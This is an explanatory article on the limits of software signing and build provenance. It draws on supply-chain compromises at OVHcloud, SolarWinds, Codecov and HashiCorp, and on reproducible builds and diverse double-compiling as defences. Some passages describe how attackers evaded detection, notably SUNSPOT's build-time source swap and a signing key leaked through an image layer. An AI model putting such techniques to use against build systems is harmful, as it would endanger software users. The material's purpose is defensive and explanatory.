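# What signature verification cannot stop: compromised builders and maliciously authored signed code

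## What a signature check on a software image establishes

Software signing ties a piece of software to whoever released it. The producer uses a secret key to make a short value called a signature, which anyone with the matching public key can check against the software. The practice is about thirty years old. Microsoft announced its Authenticode system in June 1996, alongside Internet Explorer 3.0, and Linux distributions such as Debian sign the index from which their installers fetch packages, as Kalu and Davis (2025) recount in *Why Software Signing (Still) Matters*. Organisations that run large clusters, which are pools of machines that share computing jobs, can allow only signed images to run. An image is a program packaged with its libraries and settings, ready to run.

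That rule keeps out a good deal, but it doesn't stop malicious code that enters before the image is signed, because the signature is then genuine.

### One image, from laptop to cluster

Suppose an engineer is changing the code for an image that packages a model-training job. She writes the change on a laptop and sends it to the repository, the shared store that holds the source code and its history. This requires commit rights, the permission to add changes there. Her change triggers a CI pipeline, a series of automated steps that test, build and publish the code. The build step runs on the builder, the machines and software that turn source code into an image.

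Once the image exists, a program computes its digest, a short fingerprint that changes if any bit of the file changes. The widely used SHA-256 function produces a 256-bit digest, shown as 64 characters, for an image of any size. The signer then combines the digest with a secret key to make the signature. The signing identity is the person, key or automated workflow in whose name the signer made the signature.

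The pipeline uploads the image and its signature to a registry, the server from which clusters download images. When somebody submits a job, the cluster runs an admission check, which the image must pass before the job starts. Google's Binary Authorization for Borg is an internal control of this kind. It is a case study in the specification of SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), a public framework for grading how well an organisation protects its builds and source code.

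People usually refer to an image by a tag, such as "latest" or a version number, and anyone with the right access to the registry can point the tag at a different image. OVHcloud, a French cloud company, therefore has users of its image registry look up the digest behind the tag and sign that, according to its guide. The admission check must also turn the tag into a digest, check the signature on that digest, and start exactly that digest. If a cluster checks one download and then fetches the image again by its tag, it may run something it never checked.

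### What follows when the check succeeds

The core of the admission check is a single computation:

Verify(public key, digest of image, signature) = true

The result depends on three assumptions: nobody can forge a signature without the secret key, nobody can construct a second image with the same digest, and the cluster holds the right public key. Cryptographers are confident of the first two for current algorithms. The third depends on configuration. An attacker who can edit the cluster's list of accepted keys can add their own key and sign images that pass the check, without breaking the cryptography.

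If all three hold, someone able to use the secret key signed this digest. That could be the key's owner, a thief with a copy, or a malicious program on the machine where the key is stored.

When people call an image "signed", they may have any of four claims in mind:

1. The image has not changed since someone signed it.
2. The image comes from a named identity.
3. A stated process made the image, for example the company's own pipeline working from the company's own repository.
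4. The content of the image is benign.

The check directly supports the claim that the image has not changed since it was signed. The cluster recomputes the digest from the bits it downloaded, and the check fails if any bit differs from the signer's copy.

To link this to a named identity, the cluster also needs a reliable link between the public key and a name, and the named party must still have sole control of the secret key. The signature can then identify who signed the image. Kalu and Davis point out that comparing digests can show that content is intact, but not who published it.

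A signature alone does not show how an image was built. The same key can sign the output of a well-guarded pipeline or a file that somebody compiled at home. Evidence about the build comes from a provenance attestation, a signed record of which builder made an artifact, from which source and with which settings. The record contains the artifact's digest, so nobody can reuse it for another image. The cluster checks the record's signature, confirms that the digest matches the image, and compares the builder and source repository with the ones it expects. SLSA's introduction compares the attestation to a factory stamp. Because the stamp is only as trustworthy as the factory, the framework has a security engineer examine the build platform before clusters accept the platform's key for signing these records.

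A valid signature is not evidence that an image is benign. Let m be a harmless image and m′ the same image with a backdoor added. Signing takes a key and any digest, so whoever can use the key can make valid signatures for both m and m′, and Verify returns true for both. Adding a provenance attestation does not help if the backdoor was already in the source code, because a truthful record will still show the right builder, repository and settings.

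A reviewer or a scanning program could also sign a record stating that it examined the image with this digest and found nothing wrong, and the cluster could require such a record. This is worth doing, but the signature proves that the reviewer made the statement, and whether the statement is correct depends on how good the reviewer is at finding backdoors. Similarly, a signature from a careful producer does make harmful content less likely in practice, but the evidence for that comes from what the producer did before signing, and the signature only confirms which producer one is relying on.

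A valid signature does not establish that the software's producer is honest. The first example in SLSA's list of threats is SpySheriff, malicious software that its makers offered as anti-spyware. It could have carried a valid signature with the right name attached and an accurate account of how its makers built it. The SLSA specification explicitly does not cover organisations that produce malicious software on purpose, though it can reduce the risk from insiders at an otherwise trusted organisation.

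### Long-lived keys and short-lived certificates

Traditionally, a software producer creates one key pair, publishes the public key and keeps the private key secret for years. The documentation of Sigstore, an open-source signing project under the Linux Foundation, describes the problems with this method. Users must determine whether a public key belongs to the person it names. The producer must protect the private key from theft and loss for as long as anyone accepts its signatures. If the key is stolen, the producer must distribute a new one and convince users that it does not come from the thief.

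One remedy is to keep the key in a key management service, which holds it centrally and controls its use. OVHcloud, which offers such a service, says this keeps key material off local machines and out of the pipeline's settings. The user still needs a credential to call the service, so part of the problem moves from the key to the credential.

Sigstore signs without a lasting key. According to its documentation, the signing program creates a key pair in memory and obtains an identity token, a short statement that attests to the requester's identity. For a person, the token comes from a login with Google, GitHub or Microsoft; for a pipeline, it identifies the running workflow. A certificate authority checks the token and issues a certificate that binds the public key to that identity for a short time. The program signs the digest, destroys the secret key and records the digest, signature and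 certificate, with a timestamp, in an append-only public log.

The verifier then makes four checks:

- the signature matches the public key in the certificate;
- the identity in the certificate is the expected one;
- the certificate really comes from the authority;
- the log contains the entry.

Comparing the signer's identity with the expected one is the easiest step to get wrong. Anyone with a Google or GitHub account can obtain a certificate from Sigstore's public service, so a cluster configured to accept any valid Sigstore signature would admit an image signed by a stranger.

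Under this scheme, an attacker can't steal last month's key because it no longer exists. The attacker must instead obtain a token in the right name at the moment of signing, either by taking over a person's account or by running code inside the workflow. On a Google cloud machine, for instance, Sigstore's tool automatically signs under the machine's own service account (an account that belongs to a program instead of a person), and any other program on that machine that can reach the account can do the same. The real owner can use the public log to notice a signature they did not make. Sigstore's documentation assumes at one point that signers monitor the log, but the signing procedure doesn't require it.

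### What the check refuses

If an attacker gets into the registry and replaces an image, the digest changes and the old signature no longer matches. Kalu and Davis count the parties a user has to rely on: two when the producer delivers the software directly, three with a registry in between, and four when a mirror or company cache sits behind the registry. The signature still protects an image copied to the cache, where the registry's own safeguards, such as strict logins and audit records, no longer apply. It works just as well on an isolated network that receives its software on a disk.

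The check lets someone replace an image with an older one that has a genuine signature. The older image still verifies, even if engineers have since found a serious flaw in it, because a signature does not by itself show whether an image is out of date. To block such swaps, a cluster needs a separate rule on which versions it accepts.

An unsigned image fails because it has no signature to verify, as long as the cluster rejects such images rather than only issuing a warning.

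A rule that only signed images may run can be weak or fairly strong, depending on which signers the cluster accepts. Suppose an engineer builds an image on her laptop. If the developers share one long-lived signing key, she can sign the image herself and the cluster will accept it. If the cluster accepts only the identity of the build workflow, it will reject the image, because her laptop cannot obtain a certificate in that name. Requiring a provenance attestation from the approved builder also keeps the image out.

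### OVHcloud, October 2026

On 19 October 2026 an attacker replaced the files of five published releases of OVHcloud's command-line tool, which customers use to manage their cloud services from a terminal. The replacements searched the user's disk for passwords, keys and other secrets. The files were downloadable archives on GitHub rather than cluster images, but the release page served the same purpose as a registry, so the same comparisons apply.

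The attacker used the GitHub account of an OVHcloud developer, according to the chief executive, Octave Klaba, who was quoted the same day in Targett's *OVHCloud repository hacked* (2026). OpenSourceMalware, a threat-intelligence group that reconstructed the attack, traced the account to a contributor to OVHcloud's documentation who had write access to the tool's repository. In 25 minutes, the attacker deleted and replaced the archives of versions 0.11.0 to 0.15.0, which had been public for weeks or months, according to Clubic's *OVHcloud : un pirate a glissé un logiciel espion dans plusieurs versions*. The replacement files were available for 94 minutes. Help Net Security's *Info-stealing malware slipped into OVHcloud CLI releases on GitHub* (2026) reports that the malicious program came from a workstation and that the attacker touched neither the source code nor the build pipeline. OVHcloud's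 automated tests could not catch the program because it never passed through them. Klaba blamed the company's failure to switch on release immutability, a GitHub option that prevents changes to a published release.

Users could have checked the files against several references that afternoon, with different results. One was checksums.txt, a list of digests that the project published on the same page as the archives. The attacker rewrote the list to fit the new files, so a user who checked a download against it got a match. The official install script checked no digest. Bisi (2026) concludes in *OVHcloud CLI Supply Chain Compromise* that a digest next to the download helps against a corrupted file, but helps less when the same write access covers both.

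One customer detected the replacement using a digest recorded earlier and stored elsewhere. It had written the SHA-256 digest of the archive for Linux on ARM processors into its own CI pipeline. When the archive changed, the customer's builds failed, and it reported the problem publicly on the repository, which is how OVHcloud found out. This check doesn't use a key, so being able to sign would not have helped the attacker, who would have needed a second file with the same digest. The method covers only versions whose digests somebody has already recorded. If the attacker had published a new version instead of altering old ones, the customer would have had no digest to compare it with.

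A signature check can handle new versions too. If the install script had required a signature from OVHcloud's build workflow, either on each archive or on the list of digests, it would have rejected the replacement archives because the workflow had never signed their digests. Requiring a provenance attestation would also have stopped them, since the approved builder had no record of making these files. The tampered program's build information did include the word "dirty", which the Go build tool adds when the source folder contains changes that are not in the repository, and the customer mentioned this in the report. But the mark was unsigned, so an attacker who controls the workstation can remove it, whereas they cannot produce the builder's signature.

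All of this assumes that the attacker cannot also sign. Permission to replace files on a release page does not include a signing key, and everything known about the attack fits an intruder who stayed outside the pipeline. But Clubic reported that after the attack the customer was still waiting to learn whether the account could also push code or create version tags. If it could, the attacker might have been able to run the pipeline on code they chose, and a workflow that signs whatever it builds would have signed the result.

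OVHcloud then released version 0.16.0, which is signed and immutable. One of the tool's maintainers told users that the files were reliable because the release was immutable. Immutability would have prevented this attack, but it shows only that files have not changed since publication, and a release that was malicious from the start could also be immutable.

Two weeks later, a similar attack hit cPGuard, a security product for Linux web servers. On 2 November, an attacker used a stolen access key to upload fake updates to the vendor's storage. Help Net Security's *Poisoned cPGuard update hits thousands of web hosting servers* (2026) reports that about 2,950 customer servers installed the updates and ran them with full administrator rights. When uploading and signing require different keys kept on different machines, a thief with only the upload key can deliver a file, but servers that verify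 signatures will not run it.

Attackers exploited a flaw in an automated workflow at Elementary, which makes a popular open-source data tool, and used the workflow's own access token to forge a signed release commit. ITPro's *Compromised open source package pushed malicious Elementary CLI release to developers* describes the attack, citing an analysis by the security firm StepSecurity. The legitimate release pipeline then published the malicious version as a Python package and an image, and it stayed available for roughly 12 hours. A check that confirmed only that the project's own pipeline had released the software would have passed it.

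## SolarWinds: code changed during compilation, and independent rebuilds as a check

At Elementary, an attacker forged a release commit, which the project's own pipeline then built and released. The SolarWinds attackers didn't change the repository, so anyone who inspected it would have found clean source code. They instead hid a program on the server where the company compiled that code. While the compiler was running, the program replaced one source file with another, and afterwards it restored the original. The company signed the result as usual.

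SolarWinds is a Texas company that sells Orion, a suite of programs for monitoring networks and servers. Many Fortune 500 companies and much of the US federal government used it, according to Krebs on Security (2021). The two main pieces of malicious software in the case were SUNBURST, the backdoor that customers received inside Orion, and SUNSPOT, the program on the build server that inserted the backdoor.

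### From the break-in to the disclosure

SolarWinds' *New Findings From Our Investigation of SUNBURST*, published in January 2021, dates the earliest suspicious activity to September 2019. But some months later, SolarWinds reported that the intruders had explored its development systems and email for at least nine months before October 2019, which puts their arrival in January 2019 or earlier. The company could not say how they got in, but thought they had most likely exploited an unknown flaw in another firm's product, guessed a password, or tricked an employee.

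In October 2019 the intruders ran a test. ReversingLabs, a security company that analyzed the published Orion files, found a library compiled on 10 October that contained an extra, empty class (a named container for code). The class reached customers in an ordinary Orion release, so the intruders now knew that whatever they inserted on the build server would reach customers too.

The intruders then built the real tool, SUNSPOT. The copy that investigators recovered has a build time of 20 February 2020, according to *SUNSPOT*, a technical analysis by CrowdStrike, a security firm that was helping SolarWinds investigate. The first known library with a working backdoor dates from 24 March, and Orion releases from March to June 2020 contained the backdoor. In June the intruders removed their code from the company's build environment.

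Nobody identified the backdoor for another six months. SolarWinds later found two customer support cases that it thought might be related. It had investigated one with the customer and two outside security companies without finding the cause. FireEye's *Highly Evasive Attacker Leverages SolarWinds Supply Chain to Compromise Multiple Global Victims* (2020) made the backdoor public on 13 December. FireEye, another security company, has since attributed the campaign to APT29, a group that the US and British governments link to Russian foreign intelligence.

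Once installed, SUNBURST lay dormant for up to two weeks. It then contacted the attackers' servers, using traffic that imitated Orion's own, and could copy and run files, switch off system services and restart the machine. Up to 18,000 customers had downloaded an affected version. SolarWinds estimates that the attackers hacked fewer than 100 of them, partly because many either never installed the download or ran it on servers without internet access.

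### How SUNSPOT changed one file

SUNSPOT started whenever the build server booted, under a name resembling that of a standard Windows program. It gave itself permission to read the memory of other running programs, and once a second it looked among them for MsBuild, the Microsoft tool that manages compilation. When it found MsBuild, it read the tool's command line from memory to learn which project was being compiled, and acted only if the project was Orion.

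SUNSPOT carried a version of one Orion source file with the backdoor added. The file handled Orion's background inventory checks, a sensible place for code meant to run quietly for a long time. SUNSPOT backed up the original and replaced it with its own version. Because it checked every second, it could swap the files before the compiler read the original.

A failed build would have brought developers to the server to find out why, and the intruders took several precautions against this:

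- Before the swap, SUNSPOT computed the digest of the source file on disk and compared it with a stored value. If developers had edited the file in the meantime, the digests would differ and SUNSPOT would leave it alone, since an outdated replacement might not compile.
- It also checked the digest of its own replacement, which it stored in encrypted form, so that a failed decryption would not put garbage into the source.
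- The added lines stood between instructions that switched off compiler warnings, so nothing unusual appeared in the build log.
- The intruders could tell SUNSPOT to finish any swap in progress and then stop. If they had simply killed it, they might have left a half-changed source folder behind.

When MsBuild finished, SUNSPOT restored the original file and deleted the backup. The compiled library contained the backdoor, which was roughly 4,000 lines long according to Pearce's *Malware Analysis Report for SolarWinds.Orion.Core.BusinessLayer.dll*.

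The company's signing system then signed the malicious library as usual, so the intruders did not need to steal the signing key. ReversingLabs found that the system signed the library within a minute of compilation, and the time of signing comes from an outside server that the intruders could not alter. Before anyone had discovered SUNSPOT, ReversingLabs used this to argue that the malicious code must have gone through the regular build, because a minute was too short to replace a finished library and make all its metadata consistent.

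### What the ordinary checks would have reported

SolarWinds later confirmed that the intruders had not modified the Orion repository, so reviewing the code there would not have revealed the attack. Inspecting the source folder on the build server could have revealed it only during a build.

A signature check would have reported that the library came from SolarWinds and had not changed since SolarWinds signed it. Both were true.

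A provenance attestation would have accurately named the SolarWinds build server, the Orion repository, the commit and the usual settings. A customer would have wrongly concluded that the compiler had worked from that commit, when one of the files it read did not come from there. As SLSA explains in an analysis of the TanStack attack, an attestation records what the build platform observed, and those observations can be right even when attackers control what happens inside the build. Adding a digest for every source file would not reliably solve this problem, because digests taken before or after compilation would match the original files, and intruders with this much control over the server could probably falsify any taken during it.

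Another check is to examine the finished library. ReversingLabs compared the behaviour of the October library with that of a later, backdoored one and listed six changes that it thought should have raised alarm. For example, the later library could read information about other running programs and shut down the computer. This kind of check is useful, and customers can run it without the source code. But ReversingLabs already knew which file to look at, and it sells products that make such comparisons. Someone also has to decide whether each new behaviour is legitimate in a product meant to monitor other machines.

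### Building the same source twice

A company can check a compiled library with an independent rebuild, which means compiling the same source again somewhere else and comparing the two libraries. It can't check the library against the source line by line, because compiled code looks nothing like source code. A rebuild can reveal a compromise that has already happened, whereas better build isolation, which the TanStack case illustrates, makes it harder to compromise a builder in the first place.

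For an image that is to run on a cluster, the procedure could look like this:

1. The team fixes the inputs: the exact commit, the digest of every outside package and of the base image (the ready-made image on which the new one builds), the compiler version and the settings.
2. The first builder makes the image and computes its digest.
3. A second builder, on separate infrastructure with separate administrators, fetches the same commit from the repository and makes the image again. It takes no source files or cached results from the first builder, since it would inherit any tampering along with them.
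4. A program that runs on neither builder compares the digests.
5. If they match, both builders sign a statement that names the digest, and the cluster's admission check requires both statements. If they differ, the team holds the image back until somebody has explained the difference.

For the last step, engineers often use diffoscope, an open-source tool that unpacks two versions of a file and lists their differences. A signed Windows program contains its signature inside the file, so the team has to compare the files before signing or strip the signatures first.

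At SolarWinds, a clean second builder would have produced a library without the backdoor, so the two digests would have differed. The intruders' imitation of the company's coding style would not have helped them, because comparing digests does not require anyone to recognise malicious code. The comparison would also have caught the October 2019 test, more than five months before the first known backdoored library. The empty class added in that test had no behaviour for a scanner to detect, but it would have changed the digest just as 4,000 lines of code would.

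With two builders, a mismatch doesn't reveal which one the attacker controls. A third builder helps identify it, though a majority of builders could still be wrong.

Outsiders can rebuild open-source software, and some do so routinely. SLSA describes a variant in which users install the rebuilder's copy instead of the original. This protects them from a compromise of the original pipeline even when the two copies are not identical, but they then depend on the rebuilder. Orion's customers could not rebuild it because they did not have its source code. When software is closed, only the producer, or someone the producer trusts with the source, can rebuild it.

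### SolarWinds' parallel builds

By mid-2021 SolarWinds itself was building its software in three environments with separate user credentials and comparing the results, so that an attacker would have to repeat the attack in each. In June 2022 SolarWinds announced a complete "Next-Generation Build System" and said it would release parts of it as open source.

SolarWinds' *Secure by Design*, a 2023 document for US government customers, gives the fullest description of the company's build system. The standard environment runs the build that developers have defined. It then passes each job to a validation environment, which has no internet connection and repeats the same build. A third environment scans the product for security problems before release. No single person has access to all three, and developers do not control how the company validates their builds. The system creates new build machines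 for every run and destroys them afterwards, so a program such as SUNSPOT, which waited on a permanent server for the next build, would be erased with the machine. Each step signs its output, and the next step verifies the signature before it continues.

SolarWinds uses automated tools to strip timestamps and similar data before it compares files. One exception is the Windows installer packages that customers receive, which SolarWinds says nobody can build reproducibly. For these, it records the installer's digest together with those of the components inside, and compares the components. This comparison covers the library that SUNSPOT altered, but a change to the packaging around the components would need a separate check.

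All of this is the company's own account. The design also limits how much the second build adds. The 2021 update describes builds in three environments, but in the 2023 description only two build the product, while the third scans it. The validation environment receives its jobs from the standard environment, so if an intruder can alter a job before the handover, for instance by pointing it at a different commit, both builds will use the altered job and their outputs will match.

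### Why honest builds differ

The comparison is only useful if two honest builders produce the same output, and by default they often don't. An ordinary build picks up many details from the machine and the moment, and any of them can change the digest:

- Build tools write the current time into files, archives and the image's own description. A convention called SOURCE_DATE_EPOCH lets a team supply a fixed time instead, usually that of the commit.
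- An operating system may list the files in a folder in a different order on different machines, and an archive program that follows this order will produce different archives.
- Compilers can embed the full path of the source folder, so code built in one engineer's home folder differs from code built in a temporary folder on a server.
- An instruction to install a package without naming a version fetches whatever is newest that day.
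- Installers leave logs and caches behind, and some programs generate random identifiers.

Another cause, according to slides from the 2026 Open Source Summit, is that a pipeline may build the latest state of a branch instead of a fixed commit. Two runs an hour apart can then build different code.

How often these things spoil the comparison is known quite well for container images, the usual format for cluster jobs. Solarin (2026), in *It's Not Just Timestamps*, sampled 2,000 GitHub projects that had a Dockerfile, the recipe for making an image. Images from 1,123 of them could still be built. Solarin built each image twice and compared the digests:

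| Result | Projects | Share of the 1,123 |
|---|---|---|
| Identical without any changes | 30 | 2.7% |
| Identical after fixing timestamps | 209 | 18.6% |
| Still different | 884 | 78.7% |

The remaining differences came largely from choices in the recipes. In 954 reports on mismatched images, 43% showed different system logs, 37% different caches or databases, and 20% different compiled files.

These rates may be too optimistic for a real independent rebuild, because Solarin ran both builds on a single platform, which missed differences between machines. But most of the projects had presumably never tried to be reproducible, and the remedies are mostly simple, such as naming exact versions and deleting logs and caches. A mismatch can also look worse than it is. When Solarin rebuilt an official image for the Go programming language, three of its five layers matched the published ones, including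 the 60-megabyte layer with the Go tools. The other two differed by nine bytes and two bytes.

The longer a team waits to rebuild an image, the further packages without a fixed version drift from those in the original. *Docker Does Not Guarantee Reproducibility* (Malka, Zacchiroli and Zimmermann, 2026) distinguishes three results that a later rebuild can have: an identical copy, an image with the same components at the same versions, or merely a build that still runs. Only an identical copy will pass a comparison of digests. *Understanding Build Reproducibility in the F-Droid Ecosystem* (2026) studied F-Droid, a catalogue of open-source Android apps that tests whether its apps can be reproduced. It revisited 18,904 app versions that had passed the test at some point since 2018, and found that old versions get harder to rebuild as build environments change. The second build should therefore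 run on the day of the release, and the team should archive the tools used.

Much higher rates are possible with tools designed for reproducible builds. Nix, a package manager, records every input to a build and keeps undeclared ones out. In *Does Functional Package Management Enable Reproducible Builds at Scale?*, Malka, Zacchiroli and Zimmermann (2025) tried to rebuild 709,816 Nix packages from 2017 to 2023. Between 69% and 91% came out bit-identical, a share that tended to rise over time, and more than 99% could at least be rebuilt.

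Those rates are for single packages, but an image combines many. If each of 50 packages had a 91% chance of being identical and the failures were independent, all 50 would match in only about 0.9% of cases. Teams can avoid this by installing prebuilt packages by digest instead of compiling them again, so that both builders download the same files. However, the comparison then no longer tests how those packages were built, because a rebuild only checks the steps it repeats.

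This matters most for GPU libraries, which nearly every image for training AI models contains. Solarin gives no separate rate for them. One example in the study starts from an Nvidia base image for CUDA, the company's software for running programs on its GPUs. The problems listed for that example are leftover package lists, manual pages and a download cache, none related to GPUs. Nvidia distributes many of its CUDA libraries only as compiled files. A lab can copy these files into an image bit for bit, but it can't rebuild them, so a backdoor inserted at Nvidia would pass the comparison.

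### When the bits won't match

A team that can't get identical output can instead test whether the compiled files are equivalent even though their bits differ. *No Snake Oil* (2026), a paper on verifying builds of Python packages, discusses methods for doing this. One tool, daleq, records the reasoning behind each equivalence result so a person can check it. However, an attacker could hide a malicious change in whatever the comparison ignores. Ignoring a timestamp in a file header is fairly safe, but ignoring an entire log folder is riskier if some program in the image later reads that folder.

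*Attestable builds* (2025) proposes replacing the second build by running the compiler inside a trusted execution environment, a part of the processor that the hardware isolates from the rest of the machine and that can produce a signed statement about the code it runs. A program like SUNSPOT on the host could then not tamper with the build. According to the paper, projects need only minimal changes, whereas reproducible builds take a lot of time to set up and require independent parties who keep rebuilding. But users must trust the hardware and its maker, and two builders with the same kind of processor would share that weakness.

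### How much another builder adds

A simple model shows what the extra builders are worth. Suppose that an attacker compromises each of n builders independently with probability p. Suppose also that, with probability c, some shared cause affects all of them at once and in the same way. A malicious change escapes the comparison if the shared cause occurs, or if it doesn't and the attacker nevertheless has every builder:

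P(undetected) = c + (1 − c) × p^n

The following values use p = 5% and three different values of c. They are illustrative and do not come from any measurement.

| Builders | c = 0 | c = 1% | c = 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0% | 6.0% | 6.9% |
| 2 | 0.25% | 1.2% | 2.2% |
| 3 | 0.01% | 1.0% | 2.0% |

With c at 2%, a second builder reduces the risk from 6.9% to 2.2%, but a third reduces it only to 2.0%, and no number of builders can bring it below 2%. Halving c while keeping two builders reduces the risk to 1.2%. Once there are two builders, it makes sense to spend the next month of work on reducing what they have in common rather than on adding a third.

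They may share the repository, the build recipe, the package server, the base image, the compiler, an administrator's account, or the scheduler that assigns jobs. A patient intruder who discovers a second builder will also attack it, so break-ins are not always independent, as assumed in the model. SolarWinds' intruders had many months inside the company to learn how its builds worked. Attacks that spread deliberately from one builder to the next belong in c, so c may well be larger than a list of shared components would suggest.

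Innocent differences also weaken the check, because people get used to them. Suppose there are two builders, the company ships the output of the first, and engineers dismiss a fraction a of the mismatches as noise. The risk is then c + (1 − c) × (p² + a × p × (1 − p)). With c = 2% and a = 50%, the risk is 4.6%, about twice the figure for a team that investigates every mismatch. If the engineers dismiss all of them, the risk is back at 6.9%, the same as with one builder. A team whose images fail the comparison four times out of five, as in Solarin's sample, would probably end up close to that figure.

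### Thompson's compiler and Wheeler's reply

The compiler is the best-known shared cause. Ken Thompson, a co-creator of Unix, explained the problem in his Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984).

Thompson described a compiler that recognises when it is compiling the system's login program and adds a secret password to it. The login program's source code remains clean, but anyone who reads the compiler's source can see the trick. Thompson therefore added a second trick, which recognises when the compiler is compiling a new version of itself and inserts both tricks into that version. The attacker compiles this source once, installs the resulting compiler, and deletes both tricks from the source. From then on, anyone who compiles the clean compiler source with the installed compiler gets another compromised compiler. Source review cannot find the malicious code because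 it remains only in the compiled file.

Thompson concluded: "You can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself."

An independent rebuild does not reveal a backdoor inserted by the compiler if both builders use that compiler. Both builds will contain the same backdoor and have the same digest, even if different companies run the builders. Comparing the output of two different compilers doesn't work directly either, because they translate the same source into different machine code even when neither compiler is compromised.

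David A. Wheeler found a way round this, called diverse double-compiling, which he published in 2005 and developed in his 2009 dissertation. Let A be the suspect compiler, S its source code, and T a different compiler that can also compile S. In the simplest case, A is supposed to be the result of compiling S with A itself. The test then goes as follows:

1. Compile S with T. The result, B1, will not match A bit for bit, because T generates different machine code. But if T is honest, B1 should behave exactly as S prescribes.
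2. Compile S again, this time with B1. Call the result B2.
3. Compare B2 with A.

If A contains no hidden code, A and B1 are the same program in different machine code, so they must give the same output for the same input. Compiling S with A gives A, so compiling S with B1 must give a B2 that is identical to A. If A contains hidden code that is not in S, B2 will lack that code and will not match A.

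T can be a poor compiler, and can even contain malicious code, as long as it has no attack that affects this particular source code in the same way as the one in A. To defeat the test, an attacker would have to corrupt both compilers in advance, and the defender can choose T from many compilers, including old ones that predate the attack. Wheeler's dissertation gives a formal proof and applies the method to four compilers, including the widely used GCC and a small, deliberately corrupted Lisp compiler.

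The method requires the compiler's source code and a compiler that gives the same output every time. Nvidia's own CUDA compiler is not open source, so an AI lab can't test it this way. A match shows only that the compiler corresponds to its source, so someone still has to read the source to find out whether it is benign.

### Malicious source

The same limitation applies to every rebuild. Suppose that someone at SolarWinds had committed the 4,000 lines of SUNBURST to the Orion repository, or that a maintainer had planted them in a package that Orion depends on, much as happened with xz-utils in 2024. The standard and validation environments would both fetch and compile that code, and both would produce the same backdoored library with the same digest. The comparison would pass because both environments had compiled the source correctly. Using more builders or different compilers would not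 expose the backdoor either. The peer review before the commit and the security scans before the release in SolarWinds' new process could still catch it, but only if a person or a program recognised the code as harmful.

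## Codecov: a tampered tool running inside the build

The SolarWinds intruders spent months inside the company's network before they tampered with a build. In early 2021, another attacker ran code on many companies' build machines without breaking into the companies themselves, by altering a script that their pipelines downloaded and ran.

The script was Codecov's Bash Uploader. Codecov measures code coverage, the share of a program that its tests run. The script gathered the coverage reports in a customer's pipeline and sent them to Codecov. Many pipelines downloaded it from Codecov's website and ran it immediately.

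### How the attacker changed the script

The attacker started with a Docker image that Codecov had published for customers who wanted to run its product on their own servers. A Docker image consists of layers, each of which records what one build step changed. If one step copies in a secret and a later step deletes it, the running program can no longer read it, but anyone who downloads the image can still extract it from the earlier layer. An intermediate layer of Codecov's image contained a key to the company's Google Cloud Storage, according to Codecov's *Post-Mortem / Root Cause Analysis (April 2021)* (2021). The key let the attacker overwrite the copy of the Bash Uploader that customers downloaded.

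The first change to the script came on 31 January 2021. One added line sent the address of the customer's repository and all the machine's environment variables to an outside server. Environment variables are named values that an operating system passes to the programs it starts, and pipelines often use them to supply passwords and access keys. Codecov's *Bash Uploader Security Update* (2021) reports that the altered script was online during 108 separate windows up to 1 April. A pipeline could receive the genuine script on one run and the altered one on the next, so reading the script once before adopting it was little protection.

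On 1 April a customer computed the SHA-256 digest of its downloaded copy of the script and saw that it differed from the one Codecov published on GitHub. Codecov removed the malicious line that day and informed its customers two weeks later. The comparison worked because the script and the digest were stored in different places and the stolen key gave access to only one of them, whereas at OVHcloud the attacker could rewrite both. Codecov had always offered this check, but admitted that it had not documented it properly.

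CNCF TAG Security's catalogue entry *Compromise of Codecov Bash Uploader tool* (2021) classifies the case as a compromise of source code, but the attacker changed the published copy in storage. Codecov did not yet sign the script, so this was not a case of malicious code with a valid signature. A signature check would have caught the change, as long as the signing key was not in the same storage account. Codecov later replaced the script with a signed program.

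The case matters for signing because of where the script ran.

### What a build tool can reach

The steps of a pipeline often run on one machine under one account, so a program that needs only the coverage report it uploads can usually do anything the other steps can do. It can read a signing key stored in an environment variable, edit the source code or compiled files before another step signs them, or request a signature itself if the machine is allowed to.

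Codecov is confident that the attacker made no other change to the script, so the script itself only stole information. But the attacker could have added any other instruction, including one that inserted malicious code into a customer's software during the build, as SUNSPOT did. If the customer's pipeline ran the uploader before packaging the software, the customer would then have signed the result with its own key.

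### HashiCorp's signing key

One of the stolen environment variables may have contained such a key. HashiCorp makes Terraform, a program that companies use to set up cloud servers automatically. *HCSEC-2021-12* (2021), a HashiCorp security bulletin of 22 April, disclosed that a small number of the company's pipelines had used the affected Codecov component, and that the private key for signing its releases was among the exposed secrets. HashiCorp used this key to sign a list of SHA-256 digests for each release. Customers check the signature on the list and then compare their download's digest with the one listed.

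HashiCorp examined logs, signatures and storage records, compared its releases with known-good copies, and found no evidence that anyone had misused the key. A thief would also have needed a way to deliver a fake release, such as breaking into HashiCorp's download site or luring customers to an imitation of it.

To replace the key, HashiCorp revoked the old one, published a new one and re-signed most of its existing releases. Terraform automatically verifies the plug-ins it downloads, so HashiCorp also had to issue updates for five series of Terraform that would accept the new key. Customers with their own automated checks had to update them. For the 81 days between the first change to Codecov's script and the bulletin, a thief could have made signatures that customers would accept. The keys for HashiCorp's macOS, Windows and Linux packages were separate and remained safe.

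HashiCorp then moved to a new main key with subkeys that expire. A year later, when a subkey was about to expire, HashiCorp told customers in *HCSEC-2022-11* (2022) that they could keep verifying releases with the same public key. In January 2023 CircleCI, a company that runs pipelines for others, reported a security incident. According to *HCSEC-2023-01* (2023), HashiCorp found no sign of unauthorized access but replaced every secret it had stored with CircleCI, including several signing keys.

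### Stealing a key and using one

A company can keep its signing key in a hardware security module, a device that makes signatures but never releases the key. The altered Bash Uploader could not have copied a key out of such a device. But a pipeline that signs its own releases must be able to send digests to the device, and a malicious program with the same access can send the digest of a backdoored image. The device would sign it, because it cannot check an image from the digest alone.

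The device still makes recovery easier. An attacker who can only request signatures loses that ability when the company shuts them out, whereas one who has stolen the key can sign on their own computer for as long as anyone trusts the key, and the owner has no record of what they signed. If the device logs every request, the company can look for digests that match none of its releases and configure its clusters to reject them, without replacing the key. Until the clusters reject those digests, images the attacker had signed still pass the admission check.

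Sigstore's short-lived certificates leave a similar gap, because malicious code inside the right workflow may be able to obtain one if the build platform doesn't isolate the signing identity well enough from the build steps. This lack of isolation became the central problem in the TanStack attack.

### tj-actions, March 2025

Attackers have since compromised other tools that run inside builds. One was tj-actions/changed-files, which lists the files that a code change affects. It runs on GitHub Actions, GitHub's service for running pipelines, where users assemble pipelines from ready-made steps, called actions, that anyone can publish. More than 23,000 repositories used tj-actions/changed-files, according to *GitHub Actions Supply Chain Attack* (2025), an investigation by Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks.

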